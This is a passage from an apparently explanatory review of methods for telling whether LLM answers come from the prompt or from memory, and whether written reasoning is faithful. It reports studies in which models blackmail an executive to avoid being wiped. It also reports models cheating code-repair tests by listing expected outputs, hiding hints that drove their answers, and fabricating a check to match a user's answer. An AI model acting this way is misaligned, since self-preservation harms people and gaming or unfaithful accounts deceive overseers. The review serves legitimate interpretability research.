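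Answers from the wrong source were more often incorrect. Errors were up to about 70% more frequent when the answer should have come from the model's memory but came from a misleading passage, and about 30% more frequent when it should have come from the passage but came from memory. These are correlations, and many answers from the right source were also wrong.

The probe adds almost no computation when a model runs, but each model needs its own probe, and using it requires access to the model's activations. It also works best on answers that contain a clear name, unlike a conclusion such as "Immigration lowers support for the welfare state."

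### When both sources hold the answer

The two sets of results are compatible. AttriWiki's probe gives one label to a whole answer and was trained on cases where only one source was available. WMDP-Cyber++ requires a label for each of six passages, some of which repeat what the weights contain. Trinh and colleagues did not test the probe. It could label an answer from their benchmark, but it couldn't identify the passages responsible, and the label couldn't be checked because the benchmark doesn't record which source the model actually used.

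Brink and colleagues examined some overlapping cases, using SQuAD questions that a model could answer with or without the passage. The probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context, which shows that it does more than detect whether the weights hold a fact. Brink and colleagues conclude that models tend to take an answer from the passage when they can, and they may be right. However, the correct labels are unknown in these cases, and the decoy test suggests that the answer's presence in the passage makes the probe more likely to choose "context".

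AttriWiki's labels also depend on an accurate test of what a model knows. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. For rare facts in that text, probes of the models' internals scored 84%, while the models' own answers scored 54%. A model may therefore have partly stored a name that it can't produce when asked. AttriWiki's three tests reduce this risk, but the model may still draw on memory in some of the "context" examples.

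To settle an overlapping case, an experimenter could make the two sources disagree and see which one the model follows.

### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

If a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, a model that answers "London" has used the prompt, and one that answers "Warsaw" has used its weights. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) trained an earlier probe on contradictions like this. Brink and colleagues' probe did better on such prompts (macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, against 0.64 to 0.76), although its training data contained no contradictions.

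Conflicts also make it possible to measure how easily text changes a model's answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined the persuasion score of a context $c$ for a question $q$ as

$$\psi(c,q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c,q)}{p(a \mid q)},$$

where the sum covers all possible answers $a$. The susceptibility of a question is the average persuasion score over many contexts:

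$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q).$$

Du and colleagues applied these measures to Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, open questions about real people, places and things were significantly less susceptible than open questions about invented ones for 73 of 122 topics. The difference generally grew with model size.

The persuasion score doesn't show which way an answer moved. A context that raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 90% scores 0.37, and so does one that lowers it from 50% to 10%. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures movement towards a chosen answer. The simplest version of its score is the increase in that answer's probability, which would suit a test of whether a leading prompt made a model more likely to give the suggested answer.

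*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) extended this kind of test to much larger models. The main experiments gave them 450 factual questions, each with a sentence stating a false answer. The table shows how often each model repeated the false answer. In the second column, the model had already answered the question in an earlier turn. In the third column, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge.

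| Model | False sentence only | After its own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time, so the instruction determined which source they used. When GPT-5.5 ignored the false sentence and gave the answer it had learned, the content came from its training, but it relied on its training because it was instructed to in the prompt.

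Well-known facts were harder to override. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one for 95% of the most obscure subjects and 72% of the best-known. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models resisted contradiction most on facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that this predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no similar effect from how often people edited a subject's Wikidata entry, but most of those questions concerned stable facts, such as who directed a film.

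Whether a model answers from the prompt or from memory also depends heavily on wording. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters on questions preceded by a false statement. Rephrasing the question, with the false statement unchanged, altered the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. In one Pythia model, adding a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers from the prompt from 29% to 93%. In several Qwen and Ministral models, similar filler lowered that share. Larger models relied on memory more often, partly because smaller ones had less to recall. Some of the smaller models couldn't name the author of any book in the test, even without a false statement.

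An investigator therefore can't assume that a model generally relies more on its prompt or more on its memory, and has to test it with the prompt in question. Even then, a contradiction between the two only shows which one the model uses when they disagree, not which one it would have used had they agreed.

### Recall and reading inside the model

Experiments on models' internal components help explain why a probe can tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from training. Besides attention heads, a transformer contains MLPs, which process each position separately and appear to store much of the model's factual knowledge. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) looked for the components responsible for each kind of answer. They ran a model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one with unrelated content, then copied one component's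 output from the corrupted run into the normal run. If the answer became much less probable, that component had helped produce it.

They did this for two kinds of prompt. To make the model read the answer from the prompt, they replaced the answer in the text with a similar one, such as New York in place of Seattle. To make it recall the answer from training, they replaced the answer in the text with a meaningless token such as a dash. When the model was reading, replacing the outputs of about ten attention heads was enough to bring the answer's average probability below 5%. Disrupting recall took more than 30 heads, and the MLPs mattered more consistently for recall than for reading. The most important components for the two tasks overlapped little in the three models studied in detail, which had between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

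Brink and colleagues report that Zhao and colleagues (2025) also traced recalled and read information through largely distinct attention circuits, and found that both signals can be present together without one suppressing the other. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested models with non-transformer or hybrid designs and found that recall and reading tasks activated different heads in all but one. The location of the signal is also fairly consistent across studies. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the remembered and stated answers separated clearly only in the second half of each network, and Brink and colleagues' probe relied most on middle and upper-middle layers.

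However, the heads in these circuits don't have fixed roles. Fouilhé and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which "memory heads" and "context heads" swapped roles when the conflict between memory and context changed slightly. The combined effect of altering several heads was not always the sum of their separate effects. Basu and colleagues found that even when a model answered from memory, certain heads still attended strongly to the answer in the text, so attention to a passage doesn't prove that the model used it.

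A model also learns from training which words are likely, and this can override an answer that the prompt fully determines. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, studied this in Llama 3 8B with tasks such as counting letters and decoding simple ciphers. Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt greatly improved accuracy on some tasks. Fine-tuning selected layers helped more consistently, even on answers absent from the fine-tuning data, which suggests that the model already had the information it needed. In one example, the task was to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place in the alphabet. The model wrote out the correct letters, i-n-f-i-d-e-l, but then answered "infield".

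## Did the written reasoning produce the answer?

The model that wrote out i-n-f-i-d-e-l and then answered "infield" did not take its answer from its written reasoning. Mismatches like that are easy to spot, but usually the reasoning and the answer agree. Agreement is weak evidence that the answer came from the reasoning, because a model could get its answer directly from the prompt and write reasoning that fits it.

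A prompt can influence an answer by shaping the written reasoning that leads to it, or directly, bypassing that reasoning. Both can happen at once in a transformer, because it can attend to the prompt and to its reasoning while it produces the answer. Suppose a user tells the survey agent to expect a negative effect, and the agent writes a paragraph about control variables before reporting a negative effect. If the prompt produced that conclusion directly, the agent would have reported it whatever the paragraph contained. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer, but they disagree about how to test for this.

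### Planting a hint

In the most common test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a *hint*, a cue in the prompt that points to a particular answer, in this case a wrong one. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the model acknowledges the hint in its written reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this design to Turpin and colleagues, whose 2023 study found that models' answers followed cues such as a supposed expert's opinion, while their explanations never mentioned the cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%.

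Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions from two academic benchmarks, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. Five of the hints were text, and in 10,276 runs one of these changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the written reasoning in each of those runs showed that the answer depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

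| What the hint said | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Claude as judge) | Acknowledged (phrases and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question's metadata give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
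| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Overall, the Claude judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of cases, and the other method found one in 82.6%. The gap was widest for the professor's opinion, probably because the phrase search counted any mention of it, while the Claude judge looked for signs that the model had relied on it. Models apparently mentioned the professor nearly every time but presented the opinion as a reason for their answer only about half the time. A user's statement that they expect a negative effect is much more like the professor's opinion than a stolen answer key, so the lower rates are probably the better guide to leading prompts.

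By the Claude judge's count, acknowledgement rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation, but in both families with an older and a newer model, the newer one acknowledged hints more often. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its rate in the Anthropic experiment. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. A model's acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hints were worded and what counted as an acknowledgement.

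Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on whether the hint helps. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases but helpful hints in fewer than 2%. Acknowledgements in the reasoning are also often missing from the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 hint-driven answers and found an acknowledgement only in the reasoning for 55.4%, only in the final answer for 0.5% and in neither for 11.8%. Someone who read only the final answers would therefore have seen no acknowledgement in 67.2% of cases.

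### Measuring which route the influence took

A hint experiment tests only the influences that someone thought to plant. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) looked for measures that would work on any prompt. They write $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the written reasoning and $A$ for the answer, and propose three conditions that faithful reasoning should meet.

- *Sufficiency*: the reasoning determines the answer, so the remaining uncertainty about the answer, the entropy $H(A \mid C)$, is low. It is zero if the reasoning leaves only one possible answer, and one bit if it leaves two equally likely ones.
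- *Completeness*: someone who has read the reasoning would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt. In symbols, the conditional mutual information $I(P; A \mid C)$ is close to zero. If a hint changes the answer but leaves the reasoning as it was, this condition fails.
- *Necessity*: changing the reasoning changes the answer. Testing this requires an intervention, because a transcript can't show what would have happened with different reasoning.

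Jia and colleagues describe the conditions as logically independent, but the standard identity

$$I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C)$$

means that $I(P; A \mid C)$ can never exceed $H(A \mid C)$. Reasoning that ends with "so the answer is B" leaves no uncertainty about the answer, so it satisfies both sufficiency and completeness, even if the model took B straight from a hint and then argued for it. Most of the burden therefore falls on necessity, and on measures that look inside the model.

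To estimate sufficiency, the researchers have a separate reference model read the reasoning and measure how uncertain it is about the answer. For the other two conditions they block some of the model's attention. One mask stops the answer from attending directly to the prompt, giving a distribution of answers $p(A \mid C)$. Another stops it from attending to the reasoning, giving $p(A \mid P)$. They compare each with the normal distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ:

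$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(A \mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\bigr), \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(A \mid P,C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\bigr).$$

KL-DE measures the prompt's direct effect on the answer and should be low. KL-Nec measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning and should be high. Masking the prompt may not remove all of its influence, because the model processed the reasoning with the prompt in view, and its internal representation of the reasoning can carry information that the words don't state.

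Their other pair of measures uses gradients. They take the size of the gradient of the model's loss on the answer at every token, and add up these sizes separately for the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. If the three totals are $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$, then

$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}.$$

With totals of 20, 70 and 10, Grad-DE is 0.2 and Grad-Nec is 0.7.

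Jia and colleagues checked the measures on graduate-level science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four large language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so a good measure should rate Qwen's reasoning as more faithful. Entropy and both gradient measures did, but KL-Nec gave Qwen the lower score for necessity, and the difference was statistically significant.

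Overdetermination may explain the reversal. Hiding the reasoning leaves the hint in the prompt, so a model that used the hint and openly discussed it can still find the answer there. KL-DE has a different weakness. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the score depends heavily on exactly how certain it is. Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures. The evidence for those is encouraging but limited. A measure that ranked two models at random would be right half the time, and the two gradient scores share a denominator, so one tends to fall when the other rises.

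### Training the influence into the reasoning

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can widen the gap between what influences a model and what it writes. Young reports that models trained this way to exploit hints in the Anthropic study mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Jia and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing how the model learns from its rewards. Other researchers reward models for reporting what influenced them, but these methods never score the content of the reasoning.

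They tested four changes, all of which affect only the step that updates the weights:

- The *update mask* stops the answer from attending to the prompt while the training program computes the update.
- The *gradient mask* leaves that attention in place but prevents the update from strengthening it.
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the positions of the reasoning contribute directly to the changes in the weights.
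- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in the most damaging direction, so that relying on the prompt directly becomes less rewarding.

In one experiment, a small Gemma model learned arithmetic from problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught it to follow the hint, even when the hint was wrong, and it seldom mentioned doing so. All four changes to training made it mention the hint much more often. To test whether these mentions affected the answer, the researchers changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects. As ordinary training went on, the change in the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the change in the reasoning had a similar or greater effect.

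In a code-repair task, larger Gemma models could cheat by listing the expected outputs of the visible tests instead of fixing the program. They learned to do this under every training method, and only about a third of their solutions passed hidden tests. After ordinary training, their reasoning described routine debugging and almost never included the list. CoT Gradient, FACT and the update mask made the list appear in the reasoning far more often, but the gradient mask did not.

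The researchers also trained a Qwen model on mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints during testing. The model followed these hints about as often after CoT Gradient as after ordinary training. When it followed a hint, its reasoning reflected the hint around 90% of the time with CoT Gradient, while under ordinary training that share kept falling.

### Stopping the reasoning early

Another way to test whether reasoning matters is to interrupt it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A researcher cuts the reasoning after each step, adds a marker that ends it, and makes the model answer immediately. This gives a series of answers $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer without any reasoning.

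Much of the reasoning text comes after the model has first reached its final answer. Across five reasoning models and five benchmarks, *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the point where the model, if interrupted, would first have given its final answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often moved from temporary guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step, after which further steps left the probability of that answer unchanged. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible loss in performance.

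The earlier reasoning can still contribute to the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) applied the procedure to two Qwen models solving school mathematics problems and found that fewer than 4% of the correct answers were available after the first step, with accuracy rising gradually from there. It also found that a model given a completed chain of reasoning tends to copy the stated answer without reworking the steps. The last line can therefore control the answer even when the model needed the earlier lines to produce that line.

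A model may decide sooner when the choice needs no calculation. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would call a tool. In some cases the probe could do so before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations toward the opposite decision changed what the model did in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often went on to justify the new decision in its reasoning. An agent's choice to exclude a country from a survey could resemble either case, since it may rest on a long calculation or on a preference that was there from the start.

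### Regenerating the rest

Forcing an immediate answer can hide the importance of an early sentence. If a sentence sets up a calculation that the model finishes 30 sentences later, an answer forced right after it will still be wrong. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model finish. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence, had the model continue 100 times, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. Their measure of a sentence's importance is

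$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\bigr],$$

where $p(A)$ is the distribution of answers with sentence $S_i$ in place, $A'$ is the answer after regeneration, and $T_i$ is the sentence that the model wrote instead. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ discards replacements that mean nearly the same thing as the original.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits, while each of the other four 6s needs four. The model first calculated 20 by counting four binary digits for every hexadecimal digit. In its thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal, which eventually gave 419,430 and the correct answer. Regeneration showed that the chance of a correct answer jumped at that sentence. Forced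 answers did not show this jump, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

The same pattern held across 20 responses to hard mathematics problems. Forced answers gave the most weight to sentences that performed calculations, while regeneration gave more weight to sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. With an average of 144 sentences per response and 100 continuations per sentence, the method takes more than 14,000 runs for an average response. AT2, the attention-based method described earlier, can provide a first look with less computation, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues also designed it to score the influence of a model's thoughts on its final response. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't fully handle overdetermined answers.

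If an experimenter removes an idea from a model's reasoning, the model may write it again a few lines later. In the follow-up paper *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) regenerated the reasoning until an idea stayed out altogether, then measured the effect on the outcome. They used a test scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and finds evidence of the executive's affair. Four reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail, and their reasoning included lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

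Sentences stating a motive were the easiest to eliminate from the models' reasoning, and eliminating them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect. A reader who took the stated motive at face value would probably have named the wrong cause, although Macar and colleagues point out that a motive could still influence a model even if the sentence stating it does not.

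Their experiments also cast doubt on studies that edit reasoning by hand. When they inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, or sentences taken from other responses, the effects were mostly close to zero. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects. Models seem to ignore or correct text that doesn't fit, so an edit that has little effect is weak evidence that reasoning has no influence.

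Regeneration can also show how much of an agent's decision its context has settled before it starts to reason. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed agents' runs exactly up to a chosen point and then let them continue several times. If $p(s)$ is the probability that the agent takes a particular action from situation $s$, and $\bar y$ is the average over all situations, the share of the variation in outcomes that is already fixed is

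$$V = \frac{\text{Var}_s[p(s)]}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}.$$

$V$ equals 1 if the situation fully determines whether the agent takes the action, and 0 if the action is equally likely in every situation. For an agent based on Qwen3-8B, $V$ was 0.91 when the model acted without written reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, more than a third of the variation arose after the agent had finished reading the situation. Cutting the reasoning off at later and later points showed that the decision formed gradually.

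### When the reasoning never mentions the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. A model's computation involves far more than a few paragraphs can describe, so any written account is incomplete, and hint experiments treat an incomplete account as an unfaithful one. In their hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the hint-driven answers came with reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint. Yet replacing that reasoning with three dots often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one combination of model and hint, so the model had been using the reasoning.

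They also separated the hint's two routes. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning that the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. The direct and indirect effects are

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\bigr], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\bigr].$$

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is measured by leaving the hint out but giving the model the reasoning that the hint produced. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three datasets, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. When the hint was an answer in the metadata, the direct effect generally dominated. When black squares marked the suggested option,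 more of the hint's influence went through the reasoning.

An indirect effect doesn't rule out rationalisation. If a model picks the hinted answer first and then writes an argument ending in "so the answer is B", copying that argument into a prompt without the hint will also make B more likely. Macar and colleagues' version of the experiment helps because it transfers the reasoning one sentence at a time. They took 40 responses in which DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B gave a hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of the reasoning into a prompt with no hint and had the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on.

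The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, without a sudden jump at one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. With a hint, the models wrote "Wait" 30% less often. In a related experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose CVs were identical except for the name. The reasoning in such cases almost never mentions ethnicity or gender, but the points it did raise statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in interview decisions between Black women and White men.

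Training may explain why a model's written reasoning omits a hint that influenced its answer. The essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* observes that training for accuracy teaches a model to write down intermediate results it will need later, such as the decimal value of a hexadecimal number. A sentence like "the professor suggested B" is not such a result, so a model can leave it out without trying to conceal anything.

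Zaman and Srivastava offer one more argument, which is weaker. They generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ hint-driven responses mentions the hint. With $n$ such responses, $c$ of which mention it, this is

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

For one model and the professor's hint, the figure reached almost 0.9 at $k = 16$, which they take as a sign that the model could report the hint but often ran out of room. But the figure cannot fall as $k$ grows. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses to each question would also reach about 0.9 after 16 tries, and a user normally sees only one response. The flat results for the metadata and black-square hints are more informative, since they suggest that the small models could hardly report those hints at all.

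The model that judged whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint was also unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests using only responses that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. They are right that an unmentioned hint doesn't make the other reasons fake, but the omission is still serious for someone trying to establish where a conclusion came from. For example, an analyst agent's arguments about control variables may all have affected its result, yet its account may omit the sentence in the prompt that biased them all.

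### Tracing a calculation inside the model

An attribution graph can sometimes reveal an influence of this kind in a single response. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method in which researchers train an easier-to-interpret component to imitate the original model's MLPs, then substitute it for them to create a "replacement model". This component breaks the computation into *features*, which often correspond to recognisable concepts or operations. The graph shows which features were active on a particular prompt and how strongly each contributed to later features and to the next word. Researchers can then check a path by suppressing some of its features in the original model. The arrows in a CAGE graph, by contrast, connect pieces of text.

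In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used such graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a calculation it could not do. The user asked it to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and mentioned having got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the answer of 4. The graph showed that the 0.8 depended on the user's 4. The model had worked backwards to find the number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5, although its written steps look like an independent check. For a similar problem with an easy square root and no suggested answer, the graph showed that the model did compute the root.

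The method has considerable limits. The replacement model only approximates the original, so a graph can miss part of the computation. The Anthropic researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph explains one output on one prompt, which makes the method hard to apply to an agent that writes thousands of words. The early graphs also didn't explain why attention heads moved information from one place to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns.

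### Reasoning that carries out an instruction

Claude correctly multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get 4. Reasoning can produce an answer in this way and still only carry out what the prompt suggested. Faithfulness tests show whether an influence passed through the reasoning, but not where it began. For example, a model that wrote "the user expects a negative effect, so I will choose the controls that give one", and then did so, could satisfy all three of Jia, Benton and Easley's conditions.

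Invented numbers for the survey agent show how misleading a good score could be. Suppose the experimenter can pair either prompt with the reasoning from either one, and records how often the agent reports a negative effect.

| Prompt present at the end | Reasoning written under a neutral prompt | Reasoning written under a leading prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 30% | 80% |
| Leading | 35% | 85% |

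The leading prompt's direct effect is 5 percentage points (35 − 30), and its indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 50 (80 − 30). The reasoning looks highly faithful because it carries almost all of the prompt's influence. But the prompt is responsible for the whole rise in negative reports from 30% to 85%. Removing it just before the agent writes its conclusion would lower the rate only to 80%, so the full effect is visible only when the agent starts again under a neutral prompt.

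A prompt can influence the conclusion through the reasoning without distorting it. If a user tells the agent to allow for differences between countries, that instruction also shapes the conclusion by shaping the reasoning. The instruction to expect a negative effect has the same causal structure, so measures of information flow can't distinguish the two. The instructions differ in whether other survey data could still have led the agent to a different conclusion, which these measures don't test because they leave the data unchanged.

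## Can editing the prompt show why an agent acted?

The most direct way to learn whether other survey data would have changed the agent's conclusion is to change the data and run the agent again. Researchers can do the same with an instruction, a document or a tool. They call an edited prompt of this kind a *counterfactual prompt*. Unlike deletion methods such as ContextCite, a fresh run also captures influence that passes through the agent's reasoning and notes. The basic experiment has five steps:

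1. Read several runs and form a hypothesis about what caused the behaviour.
2. Write a yes-or-no question that decides whether a run shows the behaviour.
3. Change one thing in the prompt, or in the files and tools that the agent will encounter.
4. Run the original and the edited version many times.
5. Compare how often the behaviour occurs.

The experiment that gave AI analysts different outlooks on immigration used this design. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give a smaller example in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, which picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. Perhaps the names "max" and "min" misled it. When the experimenters renamed them "a" and "b" without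 changing the arithmetic, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

### How many runs are enough?

With 30 responses per version, chance could explain part of a difference. If the behaviour occurs in a share $p_1$ of $n$ original responses and $p_2$ of $n$ edited ones, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For Gemma's error, $p_1$ is 0.867 and $p_2$ is 0.033, so the standard error is about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval of roughly two standard errors either way puts the true fall between 70 and 97 points. The formula is unreliable when a rate is so close to zero, but Newcombe's method, which is more reliable, still gives 62 to 92 points, so the names clearly mattered.

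Thirty runs of each version are far too few to detect a modest effect. Suppose the survey agent reports a negative effect in 15 of 30 runs with a leading sentence in its prompt and in 11 of 30 without it. The difference is 13 percentage points, with a standard error of about 13. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −12 to 38 points, so the sentence might have no effect or a large one. If the same rates held over 500 runs of each version, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 19 points.

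Testing many edits also raises the risk of a false positive. An investigator who tests 15 edits that have no effect, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, has about a 54% chance of wrongly identifying at least one edit as a cause.

### Automating the search for causes

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to explain behaviour whose cause nobody had planted or knew in advance, so they built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works as follows:

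1. *Sample.* The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. *Screen.* An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes the yes-or-no question, which stays fixed from then on.
3. *Investigate.* An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures the change in the behaviour's rate.
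4. *Verify.* A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One investigation costs a dollar or two in model calls. In one case, a model had turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The agent traced this to the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", because the story stayed a comedy when the prompt said "I love being accepted". In another, a model had called a tool with the Twitch channel name "xqc", which the user never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for a different tool, and the model stopped using it when the agent changed that setting.

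Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured results rather than the written explanations, since many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They count an edit as changing the behaviour if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moves the rate by 15 or less. They discard edits that fall in between. With 30 responses per version, an edit that does nothing would produce a 50-point change by chance less than once in 5,000 tries, so the threshold largely prevents false positives from testing many edits. It also excludes the many real causes that have smaller effects.

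Although an automated investigator had instructions to isolate causes, a judge flagged about a tenth of its edits for changing several things at once, sometimes by accident in a long transcript. When another agent made the same edits from a description of their intent, about a tenth of the results did not reproduce.

### Can a tool that reads activations replace the experiment?

CHIVE's results also make it possible to check other ways of explaining behaviour. If an explanation identifies a real cause, it should help someone predict what will happen when that cause changes. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor agent a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 points. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

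- An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about another model's activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of the activation at a given word.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation into features, each with a short label.

The table shows results for Gemma, with three models used as the predictor. Each score is an AUROC, the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen edit that works above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

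| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse at predicting. The result was the same for a second target model and when the researchers allowed more tool calls or tuned the prompts.

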